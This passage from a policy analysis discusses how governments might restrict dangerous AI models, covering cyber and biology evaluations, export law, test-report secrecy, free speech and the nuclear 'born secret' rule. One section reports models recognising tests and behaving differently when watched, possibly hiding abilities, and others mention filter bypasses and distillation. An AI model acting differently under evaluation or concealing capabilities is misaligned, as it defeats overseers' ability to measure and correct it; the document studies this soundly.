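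Open-weight models are a natural baseline because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. In July 2026 AISI reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it performed about as well as closed models released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards barely interfered with the tests. AISI made no special effort to bring out the open-weight models' best performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. AISI also warns that its figures cannot be used to predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump that came with Mythos Preview. If the usual lag holds, restricting a closed model gives defenders about half a year before open-weight models catch up.

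### From finding a flaw to doing damage

On 11 June Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Anthropic's tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA. An unnamed official later told Finley that the Mythos model had identified certain flaws within hours during a joint exercise by Anthropic and US intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

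An attacker who identifies a flaw still has to turn it into something that works, reach the systems that matter and avoid detection. If Warner's version is correct, the exercise may be the strongest cyber evidence mentioned in public, because the systems were real and presumably well defended. The evidence is much weaker if the official's version is correct. Neither account covers how much access the testers had at the start, or whether older tools had already missed the same flaws. The agencies know the answers, and an official who wanted to base a restriction on the exercise would need them in writing.

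AISI's simulated attacks are less spectacular, but outsiders know far more about them. The model completed entire attacks rather than only finding flaws, but it started with a foothold inside the network, faced no defenders and was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone has gained access, but it cannot say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This conclusion does not extend to companies in general, but many clinics and town councils probably run networks roughly like the weakly defended ones.

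All these abilities also help defenders. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw. The security firm Palo Alto Networks said that models of this class had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weak points) in under three weeks. Even skill at writing exploits helps, because a working exploit confirms that a reported flaw is real.

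A high score cannot show whether attackers or defenders will gain more, because that depends on who gets the model first and how fast defenders can install fixes. Developers had already fixed the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws when Anthropic described them. Epoch AI expects that if everyone got the same ability on the same day, software makers would have to patch much faster than they do now to prevent a big rise in successful attacks.

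### A laboratory trial with beginners

In biology, somebody still has to do the physical work, so testing the model alone leaves out much of the task. Results on written tests look alarming. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 found models matching or surpassing human experts in a growing number of fields, and leading models outscore experts on written questions about planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge helps beginners do the laboratory work itself.

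A randomized trial in the summer of 2025 recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks of four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone, with goals but no instructions, on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

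The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Hardly anyone did.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
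| A "typical" task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

A ratio of 1 would mean AI made no difference. The interval for the main measure is very wide, running from a cut of about three-quarters in the success rate to an increase of more than two and a half times. The estimate for a typical task uses more of the data and gives an 85.5% probability of some benefit, but Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight. They also found that more of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. AI seems to have helped people get started and get further, without helping many more of them finish.

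The trial's results make it unlikely that mid-2025 models tripled beginners' success at this kind of work, but they cannot exclude a doubling. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the completion rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The result also covers only beginners. A trained biologist can spot wrong answers, ask better questions and ignore bad advice, which Hong and colleagues suggest may be why other studies found that AI helped experienced researchers. An attacker with a biology degree could gain much more than the undergraduates did, but the trial did not test this.

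The trial also did not cover newer models. The models it tested often supplied incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which held participants back on the hardest task. Later systems make fewer such mistakes. Participants may not have got the most out of the models they had. 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The researchers advise against treating their figures as a worst case.

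Other features of the design point the other way. A real attacker would face more obstacles than the participants, who had a stocked laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one continuous project. The models ran without their safety filters, so filters cannot explain the small effect. The design also included a comparison with the internet, which makes the result better evidence of uplift than any exam score.

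Specialists and practised forecasters who were surveyed overestimated the results, predicting completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. A government that relied on an expert panel's estimate instead of measurement would have overrated both the beginners and the models.

The same high score should count for more in cyber than in biology, at least until models routinely control laboratory equipment, because cyber tests more closely resemble a real attack. A model that takes over a simulated network has done by itself most of what it would do in a real one, apart from dealing with defenders. Answering virology questions involves none of the laboratory work that a biological attack would require.

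### Models that recognise a test

Good elicitation assumes that the model is doing its best, but recent models increasingly notice when they are being tested. cheema (2026) reviewed Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, posted on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings linked awareness of a test to a real choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little indication of how the awareness had changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

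A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is in a benchmark can change its behaviour a lot. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from an exercise that offered a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the exercise belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it tentative.

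Both findings concern behaviour rather than ability, and neither shows that a model has deliberately done badly on a hacking or biology test. But a model that behaves differently when it notices a test could in principle also change how hard it tries. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

Test awareness makes a low score weaker evidence for a regulator, because a model that detects a test might hide an ability. It doesn't weaken a high score, because a model can't finish a 32-step attack without having the ability. Testers can check for test awareness by giving the model the same dangerous task twice, once in an obvious test and once as part of what looks like ordinary work, and reporting any difference.

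### Company thresholds and the burden of proof

Developers already reclassify their own models on a small scale. Under Anthropic's safety policy in May 2025, a model needed stronger protections if it had reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet shown that it was far enough below one. Anthropic applied these protections when it released Claude Opus 4 that month, although it had not determined whether the model needed them. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said the worry was that the model could help a novice terrorist build a far more destructive weapon. "We at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out," he said.

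The new protections were narrow. Filters blocked extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls guarded the weights, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems. Opus 4 stayed on sale, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model that came out at the same time, under the older standard. The company said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Someone drafting a reclassification rule would find all its parts here, including a way to reverse the decision.

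By 2026 Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated that model as having reached CB-1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, from the same month, put that model above CB-1 and, "with some uncertainty", below CB-2. In November the company decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability before it happened.

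Anthropic has changed both its thresholds and how it uses them. According to *Section 2* of the outside notes on Mythos Preview, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic later reworded the CB-2 threshold. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, records that the old wording was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model has to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

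Anthropic called this a clarification, but it appears to set a higher bar, since a model could help a competent team a great deal without replacing a world expert. In June the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and still placed it below CB-2. A company is free to change its own threshold as it learns more, but if a legal duty depended on that threshold, someone outside the company would have to agree to the change.

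Anthropic's decision in 2025 followed the principle "act unless the danger is excluded". A legislature could instead choose "act only once the danger is shown", and the two principles would lead to different decisions on the trial with beginners. Suppose a regulator would restrict a model that doubled beginners' success. The trial's interval includes 2, so it does not rule out a doubling, and under the first principle the regulator would have to act. But the interval also includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the trial does not show any danger, and under the second principle the regulator would do nothing.

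A rule that controls a model unless tests rule out danger puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, which is reasonable because the developer is best placed to resolve it. But the tests may never be good enough to rule out danger. Leading models already reach the ceiling of AISI's short cyber tasks, and low scores are harder to trust because models may recognize that they are being tested. The rule could therefore end up covering every leading model, which would make it a licensing system for all of them, even if its drafters didn't intend that.

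Requiring proof restricts fewer harmless products and gives a court something to review. It also favours developers who run weak tests, and it can be slow. Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months after the last laboratory session, and by then customers were using newer models.

The strength of evidence needed for a restriction should depend on how much disruption it causes and whether it can be undone. Extra filters and tighter security around the weights cause little disruption and are reversible, so failure to rule out a serious danger should be enough to require them. If Anthropic overprotected Opus 4, the result was some wasted computing power and some wrongly refused questions. The same standard should apply to a short delay before a developer publishes a very capable model's weights, because the delay is temporary and publication can't be undone. Withdrawing a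 hosted model that people already depend on, as the June controls did when they took Fable 5 away from hundreds of millions of people, should require positive evidence that a safeguard fails in practice and that the model behind it gives attackers substantially more than they could get elsewhere.

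## Choosing what to restrict: weights, access, outputs or the test report

When a test result justifies a restriction, an official still has to decide what to restrict. Commerce's June letter named two models. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) asked what a company exports when anyone can reach a model over the internet: the weights, the act of answering, or the capability itself. The official could also restrict the test report, which may explain how to carry out the dangerous task.

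Export law is the main legal tool in the United States for restricting weights, access and outputs. It governs what goes abroad or to foreign persons, so it doesn't stop an American criminal from using a model through an American account. A government worried about misuse at home needs another law or must rely on the developer's safeguards.

### Weights

Weights fit export law best because they are a file that someone can send abroad or give to a foreign colleague. Controlling them guards against the worst kind of loss. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that an adversary with the weights can modify the model for an attack and study it to build a rival.

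Requiring a licence to transfer a model's weights would hardly affect ordinary customers of a hosted model, because the weights never leave the developer's computers. For the same reason, it would do nothing to stop a customer who has found a way past the filters. It would also do little to prevent theft, because a thief can take the weights without a licence. A government worried about theft has to require the developer to secure the weights.

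Most of the burden falls on the developer's foreign staff. Giving the weights to a foreign engineer in California would be a deemed export, for which the developer might need a licence. Rozenshtein warns that in the long term this would make it very difficult for American labs to recruit from abroad. Universities and defence firms handle similar rules with a technology control plan, under which they screen staff, log who uses what, and audit the results. Just Security recommends the same for AI labs whose foreign employees use unreleased models.

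On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published a rule that created an entry for model weights on Commerce's export control list, under export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, the rule covered the weights of certain closed models and exempted weights that a developer had released publicly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts that the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, saying that it stifled innovation. When Commerce wanted to control Fable 5 and Mythos 5 thirteen months later, it had no list entry for weights and wrote to one company instead.

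The exemption followed a general principle of export law, which does not control published information because restricting what everyone can already get would be futile. The awkward result for weights is that a developer might have needed a licence to send closed weights to one foreign laboratory, but could have avoided the rule by publishing them.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, points out that publication is also irreversible. Each download is a complete working copy with no link to the developer, so a later patch or a court order against the developer doesn't change existing copies. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Computer hardware is an obvious one, though controlling it won't help with models small enough to run on a personal device.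 In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) adds that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. An American rule about publishing weights would not bind their developers.

Keeping weights closed also makes defenders' work harder. In an industry letter, Microsoft (2026) argues that open models let many teams find and repair flaws, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Microsoft has a commercial interest here, but independent researchers do need models whose internals they can examine. Another Just Security article warns that export controls would force developers of open models to check who their users are, which would end open access. These drawbacks favour delaying publication until a stated date over banning it permanently.

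### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The Harvard Law Review doubts that Anthropic exports anything when a foreign customer uses Fable 5. The customer types a question and gets text back, without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code.

The deemed-export rule applies to a foreign customer inside the United States only if the company has released technology or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology. Potential access does not count, and a brief look at an item may not be enough.

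For a customer abroad, the company must have sent an item out of the country. The closest guidance is in three advisory opinions, in which the bureau told companies how it reads its rules on cloud computing:

- In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) considered companies that rent out computing power over the internet. It concluded that they ship nothing to the user, so the service falls outside the rules and they need not ask about a customer's nationality.
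- In 2011 it found that a cloud company needs no deemed-export licence for its foreign IT administrators, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013).
- In 2014 it considered an online shop whose customers use software on the seller's server without downloading it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that "there is no export of software".

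The bureau interpreted "export" very literally. By its reasoning, using a hosted model is not an export of the model. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* observed that a foreigner who runs Photoshop on an American server uses it exactly as if it were installed at home.

But the opinions leave Commerce room to treat AI services differently. The customers in the 2009 opinion ran their own programs, which the provider could not see, whereas an AI developer supplies the program and can read users' prompts and the model's answers. The bureau warned that different facts might bring different obligations. In 2014 it acknowledged that "there may be export of technology" when customers use software remotely, and a model's answers might count as technology. The 2011 opinion is little help to an AI lab whose foreign staff handle the lab's own weights.

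The 2009 opinion also contains an exception that matters for biology. An American needs a licence for any service that they know will directly assist the development or use of chemical or biological weapons anywhere, even if the service exports nothing. Knowing includes being aware of a high probability that the service will do so. A test showing that a model could help make a pathogen would not reveal what any particular customer was doing, but an alert from account monitoring might. If the developer has that knowledge about a customer, the government does not need to prove that access is an export. The opinion mentions no equivalent for hacking.

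Commerce's best argument for treating access as an export is distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to a huge number of questions. This lets the model's abilities leave the country without its weights. Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted abilities from its models this way. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that the June controls arose partly from fears about a China-linked group with access to Mythos, but Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

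Harvard Law Review argues by analogy with ordinary software that answering a prompt should not count as a release under the deemed-export rule, even if the answers could be used to distill the model. The rule covers source code, which programmers write and people can read. It expressly excludes object code, which computers run and people mostly can't read, although a patient engineer can work back from it to source code.

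The analogy works for foreign users inside the United States. It is weaker for users abroad, because the object-code exclusion belongs to the deemed-export rule, and a separate rule on shipments covers sending an item out of the country "in any manner". For users abroad, the case against Commerce depends mainly on the cloud opinions. Distillation takes many questions, so it is a better reason to limit volume and check suspicious accounts than to refuse a foreign user a single answer. Some members of Congress are treating distillation as a separate problem, and Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes an October proposal for federal guidance on countering it.

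The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in Congress, would let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the Commerce Secretary decides that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The bill covers access that a company allows through negligence, which would push developers to verify their users' identities. The department would have to keep congressional committees informed about the risk behind a planned rule and the rule's economic effects, but would not need their approval.

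The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* recorded that it was still with the Senate Banking Committee in August. Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access. That inference is reasonable, though legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt about what existing law covers.

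Sanctions law is another way to restrict a model, since the Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But the statute authorizing those sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", and Legion LegalTech argued in its June lawsuit that the models and their answers fall into that category.

Under the current rules, the argument that access is not an export looks stronger, especially for foreign users already in the country. A government that wants to control hosted access should first get the power from Congress, because a court could otherwise strike down the control during an emergency.

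### What limiting access achieves

Cutting off access stops all misuse by the people it excludes, including misuse that no filter's designer foresaw. It may be the only remedy for a serious bypass that the developer can't fix. How many legitimate users also lose access depends on how finely the developer can divide its customers. Nationality is a poor criterion because users can lie about it and it is a weak indicator of whether someone is dangerous. Verified identity, a known employer or a record of defensive work would be more informative. The developer could also switch off one function, such as running long tasks unattended.

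The restriction fails if attackers can go elsewhere. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an article opposing the June shutdown, noted that two Chinese laboratories released capable models for anyone to download at about the same time. None of those models had proved equal to Mythos, and the article accepted that a control could gain some time. However, *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) says that export controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than those on physical goods.

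### Outputs

Restricting only certain answers leaves the rest of the product unaffected, which suits a model that is dangerous in only one field. The legal theory is that an answer can itself be controlled technology. Commerce's definition of "technology" and the similar definition of "technical data" in arms-export rules do not depend on who or what produced the information, so Just Security concludes that both already cover some AI answers.

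The Law Reform Institute, a research group, tested the idea on publicly available models from four leading American developers. It worked with an expert who had previously analysed for the State Department whether products fell under arms-export law. Each model produced probably controlled information in at least one category of weapon when asked plain questions, with no attempt at a jailbreak. Nobody built anything from the answers to check whether they were correct, so the result shows that models write what looks like controlled data, but not how useful that data would be.

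Export law exempts published information, which limits its reach over a model's outputs because much of what a model writes is already public. Just Security counters that a model can combine scattered facts into something no single source contained, and that an answer to one user is not publication. This argument is persuasive when the model produces a new design, but much less so when it summarizes a textbook.

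It is also unclear who the exporter is. According to Just Security, it is the developer, who decides which users get access and what the filters block. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model. Under the 2009 cloud opinion, however, the provider ordinarily is not the exporter when a foreign customer exports the results of a computation, because the customer gets the main benefit. But that opinion concerned a customer who supplied the program, whereas a chatbot's customer supplies only a question.

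The theory also doesn't support the June letter very well, because Commerce named whole models and no particular answers. Harvard Law Review adds that answers nobody has yet requested count at most as potential access.

The practical difficulties of restricting outputs are greater still, because deciding whether a piece of technical information is controlled can take an expert hours, and the result depends on who receives it and where. Just Security gives the example of an answer that needs no licence for a Canadian in Canada, may need one for a South African in the United States, and may be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. A model answers in seconds and can't verify a user's nationality or location. Blocking every topic that export law touches would make the model much less useful to engineers and students.

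Just Security therefore proposes strict expectations for the most sensitive subjects and looser ones elsewhere. A reclassification rule could do this by naming a few kinds of output and requiring filters that meet a tested standard. Filters would still let some restricted outputs through. Just Security cites research in which professional testers got past safety defences more than 70% of the time. An imperfect filter is most useful against a beginner who needs weeks of help, since each request is another chance to catch the user, and least useful when a single answer is enough.

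### The test report

A thorough capability evaluation records the prompts that brought out an ability and often what the model produced. The record may include a working exploit or a reliable way to bypass the safeguards. The Law Reform Institute kept its weapon categories secret because naming them would have shown readers how to evade the rules.

A much larger case became public on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that each company, while testing its unreleased models, had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. The flaws had existed since the methods were created. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not disclose which algorithms were affected, how they found the flaws or the exact dates of discovery, and they restricted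 access to the findings. They said there was no immediate threat to the public.

The companies handled the findings and the models separately. Anyone who learned the method could use it without either company's model, so restricting the models would not have prevented its misuse. The models might also find further weaknesses. The companies tightened security around their most capable models and began adding safeguards to commercial and internal models to stop them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not announce that they were withdrawing any product or mention a government order to restrict one.

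Secrecy of this kind gives only temporary protection. Two companies reached such results separately, so a third could too, and both companies noted that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. They have moved the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Withholding the details also prevents outsiders from checking the findings, and leaves the operators of affected systems without knowing exactly what is broken. The companies reduced this harm by pointing everyone to a remedy, the government's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Without a remedy, secrecy would have left most defenders with little they could do.

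This arrangement was largely voluntary, as far as the statement shows. Outside nuclear weapons, secrecy law mainly binds people who already have authorised access to government secrets, so it may not cover a company's own report. Export law might cover it, because unpublished technical details can count as technology. But then an American developer might need a licence to send its full results to the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the bodies best qualified to check them. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that rules meant to prevent the spread of bioweapons may be increasing the risk of them.

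Officials can avoid most of these problems by dividing the report. The public part would state the model version, the score, how it compares with other models and whether the safeguards were running. Prompts, exploit code and laboratory instructions would go only to the developer, the responsible officials and vetted reviewers, including some from other countries.

### If weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it hard for the government to impose a prior restraint, which is a requirement to get permission before speaking or publishing. If model weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint.

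People who think model weights are protected speech start from computer code, which a federal court treated as speech in the Bernstein encryption case of the 1990s. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argues that courts should apply strict scrutiny to rules on language models, which would require the government to show a compelling interest and use the narrowest means. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (Özden, 2026) argues instead that Anthropic's employees perform an expressive act when they write a "constitution" of values and train Claude on it, much as designing a wedding website was expressive in a recent Supreme Court case. That argument would help against a government that disliked a model's values, but it is less relevant to a rule about hacking ability.

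On the other side, a second article in Lawfare distinguishes weights from Bernstein's source code because people read source code, but nobody reads billions of weights to learn what their author thinks. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* considers SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Its authors disagreed about the bill's merits but agreed that the free-speech objection was "quite weak". Salib argues that a model's outputs are not protected speech either, because no protected speaker is communicating. Outputs would still get lesser protection, as loudspeakers do, because people use them to speak and listen.

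The free-speech objection is strongest when a developer wants to publish weights openly, and much weaker when a company wants to sell a closed model's weights to one foreign buyer. A duty to guard weights against theft doesn't restrict publication. The test report is more clearly speech than weights, access or outputs, and if the US government tried to suppress one, it would face a court fight like the one in 1979 over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb.

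*The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licence regardless. This is sensible because the protections would make the licence fairer even if courts decided that weights are not speech.

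In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censor to decide within a short, fixed time, to go to court if it wanted to ban a film, and to prove its case there, with a prompt ruling from the judge. A licence for publishing weights could work the same way, with a written standard for refusal. The June letter set no deadline and left it to a customer to sue. If the developer may publish by default once the deadline passes, a mistaken release can't be undone, so the period has to be long enough for a proper test.

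### Matching the restriction to the finding

The table assumes that the evidence is strong enough for the restriction in question, and gives the narrowest one likely to work.

| Finding | What to restrict | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The model is dangerous without safeguards, but the safeguards hold | Weights: security duties and a licence to send them abroad | A bypass that nobody has found yet |
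| A bypass gives the public a dangerous ability, and the developer can fix it | Outputs: a repaired filter by a set date | Other bypasses; misuse before the repair |
| A bypass does the same, and no repair works | Hosted access to the affected function, or to the whole model if the function can't be separated | Comparable models elsewhere |
| The model gives large uplift in one field, such as virology | Outputs in that field, with exceptions for vetted researchers | Skilled users who need only one answer |
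| Somebody is copying the model through mass questioning | Hosted access: limits on volume and closure of the accounts involved | Copying spread across many small accounts |
| A developer plans to publish the weights of a dangerous model | Weights: a temporary delay | Open models from foreign developers |
| The dangerous weights are already public | Only the most harmful details in the test report, with a warning to defenders | Everything that existing copies can do |
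| Testing reveals a specific flaw or method of attack | Technical details in the test report | Discovery of the same thing by someone else |

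## Automatic secrecy: the nuclear "born secret" rule

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes a whole field of knowledge about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, without an official having to decide what to restrict. This applies even to a private person working alone from library books. Congress has passed no similar law for hacking or biology. The Act may already cover some AI models, and it shows how automatic secrecy affects someone who finds a dangerous fact while testing for it.

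### What the Act makes secret

The Act calls its secret category Restricted Data and defines it as all data concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

The only exceptions are data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* (Quist, 2002) describes automatic secrecy and control over private work as unique to Restricted Data. The Act forbids passing a bomb design to anyone without authorisation, but it does not forbid a private person to work one out. Someone without a security clearance could therefore produce Restricted Data and then have no right to keep it.

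A person who discloses Restricted Data to injure the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for life. Someone who only has "reason to believe" that the disclosure will have that effect faces up to ten years. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction against anyone about to break the Act, so the government can step in before publication.

The Energy Department's rules are milder. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must personally sign any decision to classify private work. The department must announce the decision in the Federal Register but doesn't have to reveal its subject. Quist dates the first such decision to 26 June 2001, on SILEX, a laser method of separating isotopes. But the same rules presume that new information fitting the definition is secret until the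 department's director of classification has ruled on it. A private researcher waiting for the Secretary's signature therefore can't be sure whether the result is already secret, and would be wise to treat it as secret.

Removing data from the category also requires a decision. According to the U.S. Code's *Control of Information*, officials must keep Restricted Data under continuous review and release whatever they can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The Defense Department must agree if the data mainly concern the military use of weapons. Anyone may propose a release, but neither age alone nor a leak declassifies Restricted Data.

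In practice, the category is much smaller than its definition, because the department presumes basic science, most civilian reactor technology and the general effects of nuclear weapons to be unclassified. Outsiders still can't tell exactly what it covers, because the department gives its detailed classification guides only to people who need them, even when the guides are unclassified.

### Why ordinary classification leaves a company's model out

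Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, governs most other official secrets. To classify information under it, an authorised official has to decide that disclosure could damage national security. The information must also belong to the government, come from work done by or for it, or be under its control. A model that a company trains with its own money on its own computers normally meets none of these conditions.

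The position changes if an agency commissions the model or supplies secret data to train it. The government can also classify what its own experts write about a company's model. But it cannot classify the model merely because a test has shown it to be dangerous, and no rule automatically makes cyber or biology information secret. These limits help explain why Commerce turned to export law in June 2026.

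### The magazine that printed the hydrogen bomb

The government has gone to court only once to enforce the Act against a private party that refused to keep Restricted Data secret. In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and pieced the design together from public material.

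An editor sent the article to the department and asked officials to check its accuracy. They replied that a significant part of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same facts. The government conceded that some of them were public, but said the article also contained unpublished material and was dangerous because it explained certain concepts together for the first time. One of its witnesses, the physicist Hans Bethe, stated that the public literature did not reveal the design. In 1950 officials had made *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article Bethe had written about the hydrogen bomb and destroy 3,000 printed copies.

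Judge Robert Warren sided with the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, because that takes a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought the article could save a medium-sized country from following false leads. Only five countries had the weapon about 26 years after the first American test, so he reasoned that the information could not have been as easy to assemble as the magazine claimed. He also gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to ask the right questions and recognise which facts mattered.

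Judge Warren ruled against publication because wrongly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo, whereas a court could later correct a wrongful restraint on the press. He first offered the parties mediation, and when that did not resolve the dispute, he issued a preliminary injunction, the first of its kind that he knew of.

The injunction bound only the defendants. According to *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, other newspapers published the information and the government gave up. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only that the appeals were dismissed on 1 October. Morland's article appeared in November.

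No higher court decided whether the Constitution lets Congress make private work secret from the moment it is created. Warren's opinion does not bind other judges, and it came from a preliminary hearing based on written statements. The government therefore still has a power that looks strong in the statute, and it has good reason not to test it against a company able to appeal. The injunction delayed one article for about six months while others assembled the same facts. A court order against one AI developer would have the same weakness if a rival's model could give the same answer.

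### Whether a model can be Restricted Data

Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the Act may well apply to AI. If a model gives a user instructions for a nuclear weapon, its developer is probably communicating Restricted Data, even if every underlying fact is public. The Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could issue a subpoena to find out what a suspect model produces.

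Whether a model's weights are born secret may depend on who can access them. An open-weight model might be secret from the moment training put nuclear information into it, if the public could extract that information. Perhaps only the weights responsible for the nuclear knowledge would be secret. The developer of a hosted model can filter its answers, so the model itself might not be secret, and only particular outputs would be.

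The distinction between open and hosted models fits the statute poorly, though it makes practical sense. Information is Restricted Data because of its subject, so a bomb design is still Restricted Data when it is locked in a safe. A filter therefore works better as a defence to a charge of communicating secrets than as evidence that the weights contain none. If the weights do contain Restricted Data, the developer's uncleared engineers already have it. Identifying which weights hold it would also be difficult, because a network usually stores information across many weights that have other functions.

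The clearest case of weights containing a secret is a model that has memorised a leaked design document and can recite it. The weights then hold the design much as a compressed archive would. Their unusual format makes no legal difference, because the Energy Department's definition of classified matter covers anything in electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information.

A model that has learned only public physics, but works out a bomb's design when asked, is harder to classify. The word "reveals" supports the government's case, as does the department's rule on compilation, under which many unclassified pieces can become secret through their selection, arrangement or completeness. But the department presumes physics and mathematics to be unclassified, and nobody arranged the weights to describe a bomb. In Morland's case, the government objected to his article but not to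 the knowledge in his head. By analogy, the model's answer would be secret, but the weights that enable it to write that answer would not.

The comparison no longer holds when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy the model's abilities, unlike a person's. Whoever downloads the model gets abilities equivalent to those Morland had after finishing his research.

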